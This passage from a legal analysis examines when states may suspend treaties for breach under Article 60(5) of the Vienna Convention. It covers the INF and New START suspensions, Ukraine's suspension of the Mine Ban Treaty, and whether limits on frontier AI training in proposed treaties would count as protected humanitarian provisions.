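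The allies had good reason to prefer that ground. Russia had just withdrawn under the treaty's exit clause, and a lawful withdrawal is not a breach. Its earlier violations dated from 2007, and after so long the allies might have lost the right to suspend the treaty over them. No court has reviewed the allies' argument.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and agreed not to produce or flight-test them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, one of four successor states that had taken on the Soviet obligations, of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres and made accusations of its own, chiefly about American launchers in Romania.

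On 4 December 2018, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019. It expressly relied on the breach and on customary international law, which makes this the clearest recent example of a state suspending an arms control treaty for breach. Sixty days is less than the three months that Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires, but the United States is not a party to the convention and had been raising the violation with Russia for years.

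The suspension freed the United States to start work on missiles of the prohibited type. Russia kept the disputed missile and suspended the treaty in return, formally by a decree of 4 March 2019 that was to apply until the United States ended its alleged violations.

On the day its suspension began, the United States also gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. The treaty therefore ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. The right to suspend freed the United States from the treaty's limits six months earlier than withdrawal alone would have.

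### New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty.

The Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly by leaving converted launchers and bombers out of its totals. It also argued that American hostility towards Russia had fundamentally changed the circumstances since 2010. Russia nevertheless promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers until the treaty expired. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, so in its view Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it.

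By 1 June 2023 the United States had taken four steps that the State Department called countermeasures. It stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data, stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of missiles and launchers, withheld technical data from missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The United States said the measures were proportionate and reversible and that it had told Russia in advance. Like Russia, it undertook to respect the treaty's limits.

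The treaty was bilateral, so no state in C's position could have complained if the United States had exceeded the limits. The United States probably kept to them because it had little to gain from an unrestricted build-up and would have found one harder to reverse than a halt in sending data. Russia never resumed inspections, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Neither suspension nor countermeasures restored compliance under any of the three treaties. Such responses may still be useful, because a breach that the threat of suspension prevented would not appear in this record. The record is better evidence that major powers regard arms limits as conditional. They disputed one another's facts and grounds, but nobody argued that the limits were humanitarian and therefore protected by Article 60(5). Nobody argued this even for the 1987 missile treaty, whose preamble recalled that nuclear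 war would be devastating for all mankind. If such a sentence were enough to make a treaty humanitarian, hardly any nuclear arms treaty could be suspended.

### Weapons bans with a humanitarian purpose

Five treaties each ban a whole category of weapon, at least partly for humanitarian reasons. They differ in whether they expressly ban using the weapon and whether a party may withdraw during a war.

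| Treaty | Express ban on use? | Notice to leave | May a party leave while at war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No, but its parties agreed in 1996 that it effectively covers use | Three months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | 90 days | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Yes | Six months | Only once the conflict ends |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Yes | Six months | Only once the conflict ends |
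| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Yes | Twelve months | Only once it is no longer a party to the conflict |

Mohammed Gomaa, who published a book on suspension for breach in 1996, argued that disarmament agreements can serve a humanitarian objective and so come under Article 60(5). Chatinakrob applies this argument to the Mine Ban Treaty, which did not yet exist when Gomaa wrote. The treaty's preamble states its humanitarian purpose plainly, beginning with the determination to end the suffering caused by mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", mostly civilians. The preambles of the cluster munitions and nuclear weapons bans contain similar passages about victims.

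Simma and Tams are more cautious, treating agreements that serve both humanitarian and wider community interests as a mixed category whose place under Article 60(5) is uncertain. They also include promises not to use particular weapons among the interdependent obligations in Article 60(2)(c).

Article 60(5) can still protect an obligation that is interdependent. Paragraph 5 excludes all of paragraph 2, including 2(c), so the other parties cannot suspend a protected obligation for breach even if it meets the conditions of 2(c). Calling a ban interdependent only identifies which power of suspension they would have if paragraph 5 did not apply.

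A better argument against Gomaa is that almost every disarmament treaty is meant to spare people suffering in some way. If that were enough for Article 60(5) to apply, Article 60(2)(c), which the Commission wrote with disarmament in mind, would have very little left to apply to. None of the examples Bindschedler gave when he raised the humanitarian exception was a weapons ban, and nobody at the conference seems to have thought that the exception would remove disarmament from Article 60(2)(c).

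States have also treated a ban on use as reciprocal. In 1970, Richard Baxter and Thomas Buergenthal regarded the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, as a humanitarian treaty. Yet many states joined it with reservations saying it would stop binding them towards an enemy that used such weapons first. The United States made one for gas when it ratified the Protocol in 1975. The drafters of the later treaties tried to prevent this. Under all the bans in the table, states promise "never under any circumstances" to engage in the listed conduct, or use nearly the same words, and the mine, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons bans prohibit all reservations.

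### Using a weapon, making it and letting inspectors in

An intermediate view classifies each provision of a weapons ban separately. On this view, a party can respond to another's breach by suspending limits on making the weapon and duties to accept inspections or file reports, but not the ban on using it. This fits Article 60(5), which looks to the character of each provision as well as that of the treaty.

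Suppose A and B are at war, both are parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, and B lays mines along A's roads. The breach specially affects A, so under the ordinary rules A could suspend the treaty towards B and lay its own mines. But those mines would remain after the fighting ended, and the people who stepped on them would mostly have had nothing to do with B's breach. Article 60(5) exists to prevent this kind of result. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians.

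A ban on a defensive weapon such as mines affects the military balance as much as a limit on tanks does, and A could argue that it wants the mines only to stop B's army. But the ban also protects civilians, because mines harm farmers as well as soldiers. The ban on use has a strong claim to protection from suspension, and so do the duties to clear mined land and to help victims. An intermediate view that covered only use would leave those duties out.

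The ban on production is harder to classify. If A builds a mine factory because B has built one, the factory injures nobody as long as A respects the ban on use. Article 60 lets a state suspend a treaty in part, so A could suspend the ban on production and keep the ban on use. A might want a stockpile to deter an invasion, or to have mines ready if it later leaves the treaty.

Supporters of Gomaa's view have two possible replies, but neither is decisive. The first is that Article 1 of the treaty bans production, stockpiling and use in the same absolute terms. But parties can draft a business treaty in absolute terms too, and Article 60(5) depends on what a provision protects. The second is that a government with a stockpile of mines is more likely to use them when a war goes badly. The same reasoning applies to every weapon, so if it settled the matter, parties could not suspend ordinary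 arms limits either.

The intermediate view works less well for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no separate article on use and consists mainly of bans on developing, producing and keeping the weapons. On a strict version of the view, its main promises would all be open to suspension, although few weapons are more repugnant. Using them would still be unlawful under the 1925 Protocol and custom. But production alone can kill people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people who lived or worked nearby. A ban on production therefore relates to the protection of the human person, and the better version of the intermediate view would include it.

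State practice gives this some support. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued a secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the Convention. Despite this grave breach, the United States and Britain did not suspend the Convention, and instead negotiated an agreement with Russia on visits to suspect sites. The two governments may have believed they had no right to restart their own programmes, but they may equally have had no wish to. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed.

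Duties to report and to accept inspections have the weakest claim to protection from suspension. If B keeps inspectors out of its chemical plants and A does the same in response, both have more opportunity to cheat, but neither refusal itself exposes anyone to toxic chemicals. The earlier comparison with Red Cross visits to prison camps only partly fits, because those visits protect identifiable people who are already in danger. Reporting how many mines a state has destroyed protects people less directly.

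The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a way to penalize a violator while keeping every other party bound. The conference of its parties may restrict or suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a violation. In April 2021, the conference suspended Syria's right to vote after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

The intermediate view, with these corrections, fits Article 60(5) better than accepting or rejecting a treaty as a whole, though no court has adopted it. It also matters for treaties outside the traditional weapons field, including limits on AI development, which restrict making AI systems and leave their use to other rules.

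### Ukraine and the Mine Ban Treaty

Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty in July 2025, while Russia was laying mines on a large scale. Russia has never joined the treaty, so its mine-laying did not breach it, and the suspension does not test these arguments.

Article 20(3) of the Ottawa Convention restricted Ukraine's ability to withdraw during the war. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state engaged in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that the ministry justified releasing the country from the treaty by citing Russia's extensive use of mines since 2014 and the advantage Russia had gained from their mass use after the 2022 invasion. The ministry said Ukraine could not have foreseen this when it signed and ratified the treaty,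 and that the ban now restricted its right to self-defence.

Within days, parliament passed a law suspending the treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), the law states that the decision was guided by Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on a fundamental change of circumstances. The notice Ukraine sent to the UN Secretary-General on 18 July, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention but no particular article. It also says that the suspension had begun the day before, although the ordinary procedure requires at least three months' notice.

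In April 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, again invoked self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, quotes him as saying that Ukraine was protecting its people "here and now" and denying that reciprocity was the issue.

The Commission's 2011 draft articles on armed conflict and treaties, which Roscini discusses in relation to nuclear-free zones, provide some authority for a state acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty that is incompatible with that right. But this argument is hard to apply to a weapons ban that the parties expressly made for wartime. A state that fights in self-defence must still obey the law of war, and if necessity alone released it from limits on weapons, those limits would cease to apply in the wars where they matter most.

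#### What the other parties replied

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent objections to Ukraine's suspension on 17 October 2025, and Norway did so on 20 October, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). These objections came just within the three months allowed by Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, counting from 21 July, when the UN circulated Ukraine's notice. Ireland objected to Ukraine directly and wrote to the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs about its objection on 11 November. Colombia sent an objection to the UN Secretary-General on 4 December. France, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom also made statements or sent communications about the suspension.

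Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines, but considered the suspension incompatible with both the treaty and the Vienna Convention and said it had no legal effect. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) added that suspending the treaty in wartime could amount to a reservation, which the treaty forbids.

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December. Ukraine did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The parties present affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage with them within the treaty's framework. This is strong evidence of how the parties understand their treaty, but it isn't quite an interpretation agreed by all of them, because Ukraine, the state most concerned, was absent. The report also does not discuss Article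 62.

The meeting also welcomed Ukraine's updated work plan for clearing mined land. So Ukraine was still taking part in the treaty's work on removing mines while it claimed to be free to lay them. This resembles the intermediate view's division between protected and suspendable duties, but reverses it, because the ban on use should be among the last obligations to be suspended.

#### Is the change-of-circumstances argument any good?

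In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a law professor at the University of Geneva, takes Ukraine's argument seriously. He accepts that no international tribunal has upheld a plea of fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. But he suggests that Ukraine might have joined on the implied condition that it would never have to fight at a disadvantage against a state willing to use mines. He also points out that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, but not changes they merely could have foreseen.

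Kolb nevertheless concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty with immediate effect. Even if Article 62 applied, Ukraine would have to follow a procedure that involves the other parties. He also considers whether a right to withdraw includes a lesser right to suspend. Such a right would not help Ukraine during the war, because suspension would be subject to the same delay as withdrawal.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) rejects the argument more firmly. It argues that the treaty's prohibitions, which apply "under any circumstances", still apply in a war larger than Ukraine expected. The exit clause supports this reading, because its drafters considered what should happen if a party wanted to leave during a war and decided that the party should stay in the treaty.

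Two further facts count against Ukraine. Russia was already outside the treaty when Ukraine ratified it in December 2005, so Ukraine knew it was accepting a limit that its neighbour had not. Ukraine also says that Russia had been using mines against it since 2014. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to invoke a change of circumstances through acquiescence, just as it can for a breach. Ukraine could answer that the decisive change came in 2022, but it still waited more than three years after that to act.

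#### Where Article 60(5) comes in

The governments do not appear to have raised Article 60(5) in their exchange. Ukraine did not claim that another party had breached the treaty, and the meeting's report does not mention the article. This was probably inevitable, since Russia is not a party to the treaty and so cannot breach it.

Kolb's Lieber Institute article concludes that if Russia had been a party to the treaty, Article 60(5) would "probably" have prevented Ukraine from suspending it for breach. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* reaches the same conclusion with more confidence, though it misnumbers the provision as Article 59(5). These are two scholarly opinions about a hypothetical case, so they give the humanitarian view only modest support.

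They also leave open how much of the treaty would survive. Kolb describes it as mainly a disarmament treaty, but partly humanitarian law where it covers the use of mines. The United Nations places the mine ban in *Chapter XXVI* of its treaty collection, titled "Disarmament". By contrast, in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw*, Türk classed the treaty with other humanitarian law treaties designed mainly for armed conflict. If Russia had been a party and had laid the same mines, Article 60(5) would most likely have kept Ukraine bound by the ban on use, but Ukraine would have had a respectable argument for suspending the ban on production.

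#### The position in November 2026

An April 2026 copy of the UN's list of parties still included Ukraine and did not mention the suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published on 24 November, counts Ukraine among 162 parties and considers it fully bound. According to the report, Ukraine has acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines, including types delivered by drone, despite the prevailing legal view that it remains bound.

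Ukraine, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland are all parties to the Vienna Convention. If the Convention's dispute procedure applies, any of them has been able to take the dispute to non-binding conciliation since 17 October 2026, twelve months after the first objections.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had the easier option of withdrawing. All five gave notice in the summer of 2025, also because of the threat from Russia, and had left by 20 February 2026. Because they were at peace, they did not have to prove a breach or a change of circumstances, and Article 60(5) could not have prevented their withdrawal.

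## Are AI development limits humanitarian provisions under Article 60(5)?

No treaty limiting frontier AI development appears to be in force or under negotiation as of late November 2026. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than thirty political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. The agreement that President Trump and several technology executives signed in September is not a treaty and deals mainly with self-regulation.

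International lawyers have also started to write about the subject. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But people who work on AI risk have written most of the complete treaty texts.

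### The proposed treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has produced the most detailed draft, in two versions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition and at first make its decisions alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), published on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the institute, would create an international agency with a council of fifteen states. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

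Both versions are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the limit that states A, B and C accepted in the earlier example. They also ban any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. A party must report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins. Under the agency version, the agency may monitor the run and order a pause if the system shows worrying capabilities. Under the coalition version, both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing.

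Most of the other clauses make the training ban harder to evade. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors must be in a declared site where inspectors can monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The draft also restricts research that would make frontier AI more capable, allow training on ordinary consumer hardware or produce better AI chips. This is because a ban on large training runs would achieve little if better methods let developers reach the same capability with small ones.

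The agency can change the thresholds, and two-thirds of its council can authorise a run above 10^24 FLOP for a purpose that the agency's head considers safe, such as medical technology.

The preamble partly supports treating the limits as humanitarian provisions under Article 60(5), because the parties declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". But they also recall "the precedent of prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements", which suggests that the treaty is an arms control agreement rather than a humanitarian one.

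Other proposals are shorter or milder. The main provision of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty is also a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would allow training above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight, with audits of developers' models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if it judged the risks unacceptable.

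### An argument for protection

No court has had occasion to decide whether Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention covers a limit on AI training, and MIRI's draft does not mention the Convention. A state that wanted the protection would have to construct the argument from the wording of the article and of its own treaty. It could argue as follows:

1. The training limit exists to prevent mass death.
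2. A provision that exists to prevent mass death relates to the protection of the human person.
3. A treaty whose main purpose is to prevent mass death has a humanitarian character.
4. Therefore the limit is a protected provision, and no party may suspend it because another party has breached the treaty.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because the premises match the two tests in Article 60(5), one for the provision and one for the treaty. But each premise can be challenged, and the argument is much stronger on some points than on others.

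### Does the limit exist to prevent mass death?

In MIRI's draft treaty, the training limit plainly relates to the protection of the human person, as Article 60(5) requires. The preamble states the treaty's purpose, and the definitions tie the limit to that purpose by treating any unauthorised development above it as an attempt to create superintelligence.

A state that wanted to suspend the limit might reply that the danger is in dispute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts differ, citing a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes it as uncertain whether even a more familiar danger,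 that AI will help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, is real or hypothetical. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes sharp differences in how governments perceive the risks, particularly between rich and poor countries.

Whether Article 60(5) applies depends on the character of the treaty, which the parties settle when they write it. If state A ratifies a treaty whose preamble describes superintelligence as a threat to every human life, it can't credibly claim after state B's breach that it never believed this. A treaty can be about preventing a danger that isn't probable, since even a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

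This answer is good only for a treaty with a preamble like MIRI's. Some of the governments that would have to sign such a treaty have companies building the most advanced AI systems, and they may be reluctant to declare that those companies might kill everyone. A preamble about "managing the risks of advanced AI" would be easier to negotiate, but it would make the premise much harder to prove.

The state could also object that the link between the limit and any death is too indirect, because a training run that passes 10^24 FLOP does not in itself kill anyone. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they set the limit low for that reason. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model released the same year, took about 5 × 10^24. Both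 would have exceeded the limit, and neither has caused a catastrophe.

But a safety rule normally leaves a margin, and humanitarian treaties contain such rules. The Third Geneva Convention requires every prisoner-of-war camp to have an infirmary, even though on most days no prisoner would die for lack of one. The margin in an AI limit would also shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years after the treaty began could produce a system that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The research restrictions are meant to slow this improvement but may not stop it.

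The analogy with the infirmary is imperfect, since some prisoners will certainly fall ill, while nobody can be certain that an AI system will ever kill anyone. But the article requires only that a provision relate to protection, so the first premise still holds for MIRI's text.

### Is this the protection of the human person?

Bindschedler's example treaties restrain a state from harming people it holds, governs or attacks. An AI limit would protect everyone on earth from an outcome that the state training the system presumably doesn't want. One could argue that such a limit protects humanity, or international security, rather than the "human person".

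Established law is already wider than this objection implies, because a humanitarian treaty can require a state to protect people who are neither in its hands nor under its attack. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. The victims were in Bosnia, and the Court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had influence over the killers and had failed to use it.

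It can also require a state to protect people from accidents. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated their right to life, because the authorities knew of the danger and did too little about it. A duty to stop companies from training dangerous AI systems resembles the duty to make a rubbish tip safe, although the danger from methane is much better established than the danger from AI.

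Article 60(5) exists mainly to keep people from suffering for their government's breach. If a run of 10^25 FLOP endangers every human life, then A would endanger people in B, in C and in A itself by suspending the provision and conducting one, though none of them chose B's breach. The article's rationale therefore applies to them at least as well as it does to prisoners.

The phrase "relating to the protection of the human person" can therefore cover the training limit, but it can also cover much else. Rules on aircraft maintenance, reactor cooling and the transport of chemicals all protect people from fatal accidents, yet hardly anyone would call the treaties that contain them humanitarian. Article 60(5) excludes these rules because it also requires the treaty as a whole to be humanitarian in character, and that requirement is the main difficulty for AI limits.

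### Would the treaty have a humanitarian character?

If preventing mass death makes a treaty humanitarian, nearly every nuclear arms treaty is humanitarian too. The preamble of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war", and MIRI's drafters cite it as a model for their own. Yet states have treated nuclear arms limits as open to suspension, so protecting all of them would conflict with decades of practice.

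A defender of the AI limit can try to distinguish it from a limit on nuclear warheads. A warhead in a silo kills nobody until a government decides to launch it, so a state can suspend a limit on warheads and still obey every rule about using them. Scher and colleagues, who set out MIRI's theory of superintelligence, separate the danger that people will misuse AI as a tool from the danger that a system will stop being a passive tool and disempower humanity by itself. If the second danger is real, the system could kill people without anyone deciding to use it after it is created, so a rule about use would come too late.

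There is some precedent for treating such cases differently. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was a reason to protect the ban on producing biological weapons as well as the ban on using them. Another example is the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Its preamble refers to ending radioactive contamination, and fallout reaches people whether or not there is a war. The distinction would probably extend Article 60(5) to parts of these two treaties but not to ordinary limits on warheads and missiles, which is a tolerable result.

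However, this distinction works only for accidents in which a system escapes control. If A and B limited training mainly because they feared cyberattacks, new biological weapons or the use of AI in war, a person would still have to decide to do harm, so the limit would again resemble a limit on warheads. Some governments may well worry more about these dangers than about a system that acts by itself.

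#### Limits that also preserve a balance of power

States would not accept an AI limit purely out of concern for human life. Advanced AI may bring wealth and military strength, so each party would want to be sure that its rivals were not getting ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these motives. They write that their proposed agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of the United States and China. Under it, the United States would give up its lead in AI, and each country would have a veto.

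A treaty can be humanitarian even if states had mixed motives for accepting it. Governments accepted the Third Geneva Convention partly because they wanted their own soldiers back alive, and it is still the clearest example of a humanitarian treaty. A fairer test is to imagine that one of the treaty's purposes disappeared. States would still have a reason to forbid starving prisoners of war even if the prisoners had no military value. Limits on tanks are different, because states would have nearly as much reason to keep them if tanks never killed a civilian.

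This test makes it hard to identify the main purpose of an AI limit, because either the strategic purpose or the protective one would be enough reason to keep it. Suppose scientists proved that superintelligence could not escape control but would still determine who wins wars. Some parties would want to keep the limit for strategic reasons. Scher and colleagues even recommend their agreement to people who are not worried about losing control of AI, on the ground that it would also reduce geopolitical instability and unemployment. If scientists instead proved that superintelligence had no military value but would probably kill everyone, all the parties would want to keep the limit.

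The treaty would therefore fall into Simma and Tams's uncertain mixed category, for which Chatinakrob would look first at the preamble and context. In MIRI's draft, the sentence about the deaths of all people favours protection, as does the commentary's suggestion that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Most of the rest weighs against protection. The preamble places the treaty in the tradition of arms control, the precedents in the commentary are largely treaties on warheads, missiles, warships and chemical weapons, and the exit clause borrows the language of nuclear treaties. The draft does ban reprisals, but that ban protects states that use force to enforce the treaty, whereas the bans that Article 60(5) singles out protect people.

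The power to authorise larger runs also counts slightly against classing the limits as humanitarian provisions. A council that can approve a run of 10^25 FLOP for medical research is regulating a dangerous activity, much as a government licenses reactors, whereas no council could license the starvation of prisoners. But many existing humanitarian protections allow exceptions, and an exception for safe runs is at least consistent with a purpose of saving lives.

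The third premise is therefore the weakest. A court could accept it for a treaty devoted to preventing human extinction, but doing so would extend the category of humanitarian treaties beyond those that courts have recognised so far. A court would more likely reject it for a text like MIRI's, which is framed as arms control.

### Does performance depend on what others do?

Opponents of protection can also argue that an AI limit is plainly interdependent, like the tank limit in the earlier example, and that states must be free to suspend such an obligation when a rival cheats. Much of the evidence comes from Scher and colleagues, who estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The preamble of the If Anyone Builds It version recognises that the treaty's stability depends on verifying that all parties comply.

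Interdependence does not defeat the argument, because Article 60(5) can protect interdependent obligations too. But it is evidence about whether a limit is humanitarian in character. If A would never have accepted the limit without B's promise, it is less natural to call that limit a humanitarian duty that A owes to everyone.

What the parties fear determines whether the limit is interdependent. Suppose that a run of 10^25 FLOP has a 10 per cent chance of producing a system that kills everyone, and that the risks of different runs are independent. B's run alone creates a 10 per cent risk, but if A responds with its own run, the chance that at least one of them produces such a system is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. A would nearly double the danger to its own population and to C's. On these assumptions, A has a reason to respect the limit whatever B does, and the limit starts to look integral,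 like the ban on genocide.

Now suppose A is confident that superintelligence will obey whoever builds it. The danger is then that B will build it first and use it against A. A's own run may be the only way to prevent this, and continued restraint would leave A's population at B's mercy. In that case, the limit is as interdependent as a limit on tanks.

Real governments would probably believe some of each. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. That would be a strange calculation under a purely integral obligation such as the ban on genocide, because one state's genocide cannot justify another's. The arithmetic also assumes that A's run adds danger without removing any. If A could use its system to stop B's, the total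 risk might fall, but counting on this would be rash because nobody yet knows how to control the technology.

The best reply in favor of protection is that the treaty can record which danger the parties feared. If the preamble states that superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who builds it, as MIRI's draft in effect does, a party cannot easily argue later that its own superintelligence would be safe. This weakens the case for suspension, but it doesn't remove the practical pressure on a government that has just learned of a rival's secret training run.

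### Which clauses have the best claim?

Article 60(5) applies to individual provisions, so some parts of an AI treaty could qualify even if others do not. The table rates the main clauses of MIRI's draft and a ban on using AI to attack civilians, which is not in the draft but might be in a future treaty. The ratings assume a treaty with the draft's mix of purposes.

| Clause | Candidate for protection | Main reason |
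|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | Arguable | Meant to prevent deaths, but set well below any known danger and useful for a balance of power |
| Duty to obey an order to pause a run with worrying capabilities | Arguable, and better than the training ban | Responds to signs of danger in a particular system |
| Monitoring of chips | Weak | Helps to enforce the ban but protects nobody directly |
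| Inspections | Weak | Protect people only by deterring and exposing violations |
| Ban on research into better AI methods | Weak | Several further steps lie between the research and any harm |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Arguable | Protects identifiable people, but perhaps in the wrong kind of treaty |
| Ban on using AI to attack civilians (not in the draft) | Strong | Protects people under attack, like established humanitarian law |

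The duty to obey a pause order is a better candidate for protection under Article 60(5) than the fixed limit because it depends on evidence about a particular system. If monitors find that a model in training can design a new pathogen, letting the run continue exposes people to a danger the monitors have observed. The conditional treaty would rely on such orders, since its institutes could pause a project once they judged the risk unacceptable. It might therefore have a better claim to protection than a strict cap, even though it would permit much more training.

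If Article 60(5) protected the training ban but not inspections, compliance with the ban could become hard to check. The If Anyone Builds It version requires a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the agency's request. Suppose B refuses, and A responds by suspending its own duty to admit them. A would still have to obey the ban, but B could no longer check that it did, and each side would soon suspect the other. This is a reason to write better rules for inspections, but it isn't a good reason to call them humanitarian, because the same argument would apply to inspections under almost every arms control treaty.

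The research ban has an even weaker claim to be a humanitarian provision. A new training method could kill people only if someone used it in a large run, the run produced a dangerous system, and that system escaped control or was misused. The ban would also restrict what researchers may study, teach and publish, so human rights lawyers might see it as a threat to individuals as much as a protection for them.

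Taken alone, the whistleblower clause is the most recognisably humanitarian clause in the draft. It forbids states to imprison, assault or otherwise punish people who report violations, and requires states to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. If state A responded to state B's illegal training run by jailing a citizen who had reported A's own violations, an individual would suffer for a quarrel between governments. The clause easily meets Article 60(5)'s requirement that a provision relate to the protection of the human person. It may still fall outside the article because the treaty containing it must also be of a humanitarian character. An arrested foreigner's right to contact a consulate probably fails for that reason. Human rights law would still protect the whistleblower from the worst treatment, though it might not guarantee asylum.

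A ban on using AI to attack civilians would have the strongest claim to protection under Article 60(5), but it might add the least to existing law. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, and under Article 43 those rules would still apply if an AI treaty were suspended. The ban would matter mostly if it went further, for example by forbidding certain kinds of AI-controlled weapons altogether.

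### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Governments have discussed prohibiting such weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

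The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insists that a binding treaty is still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

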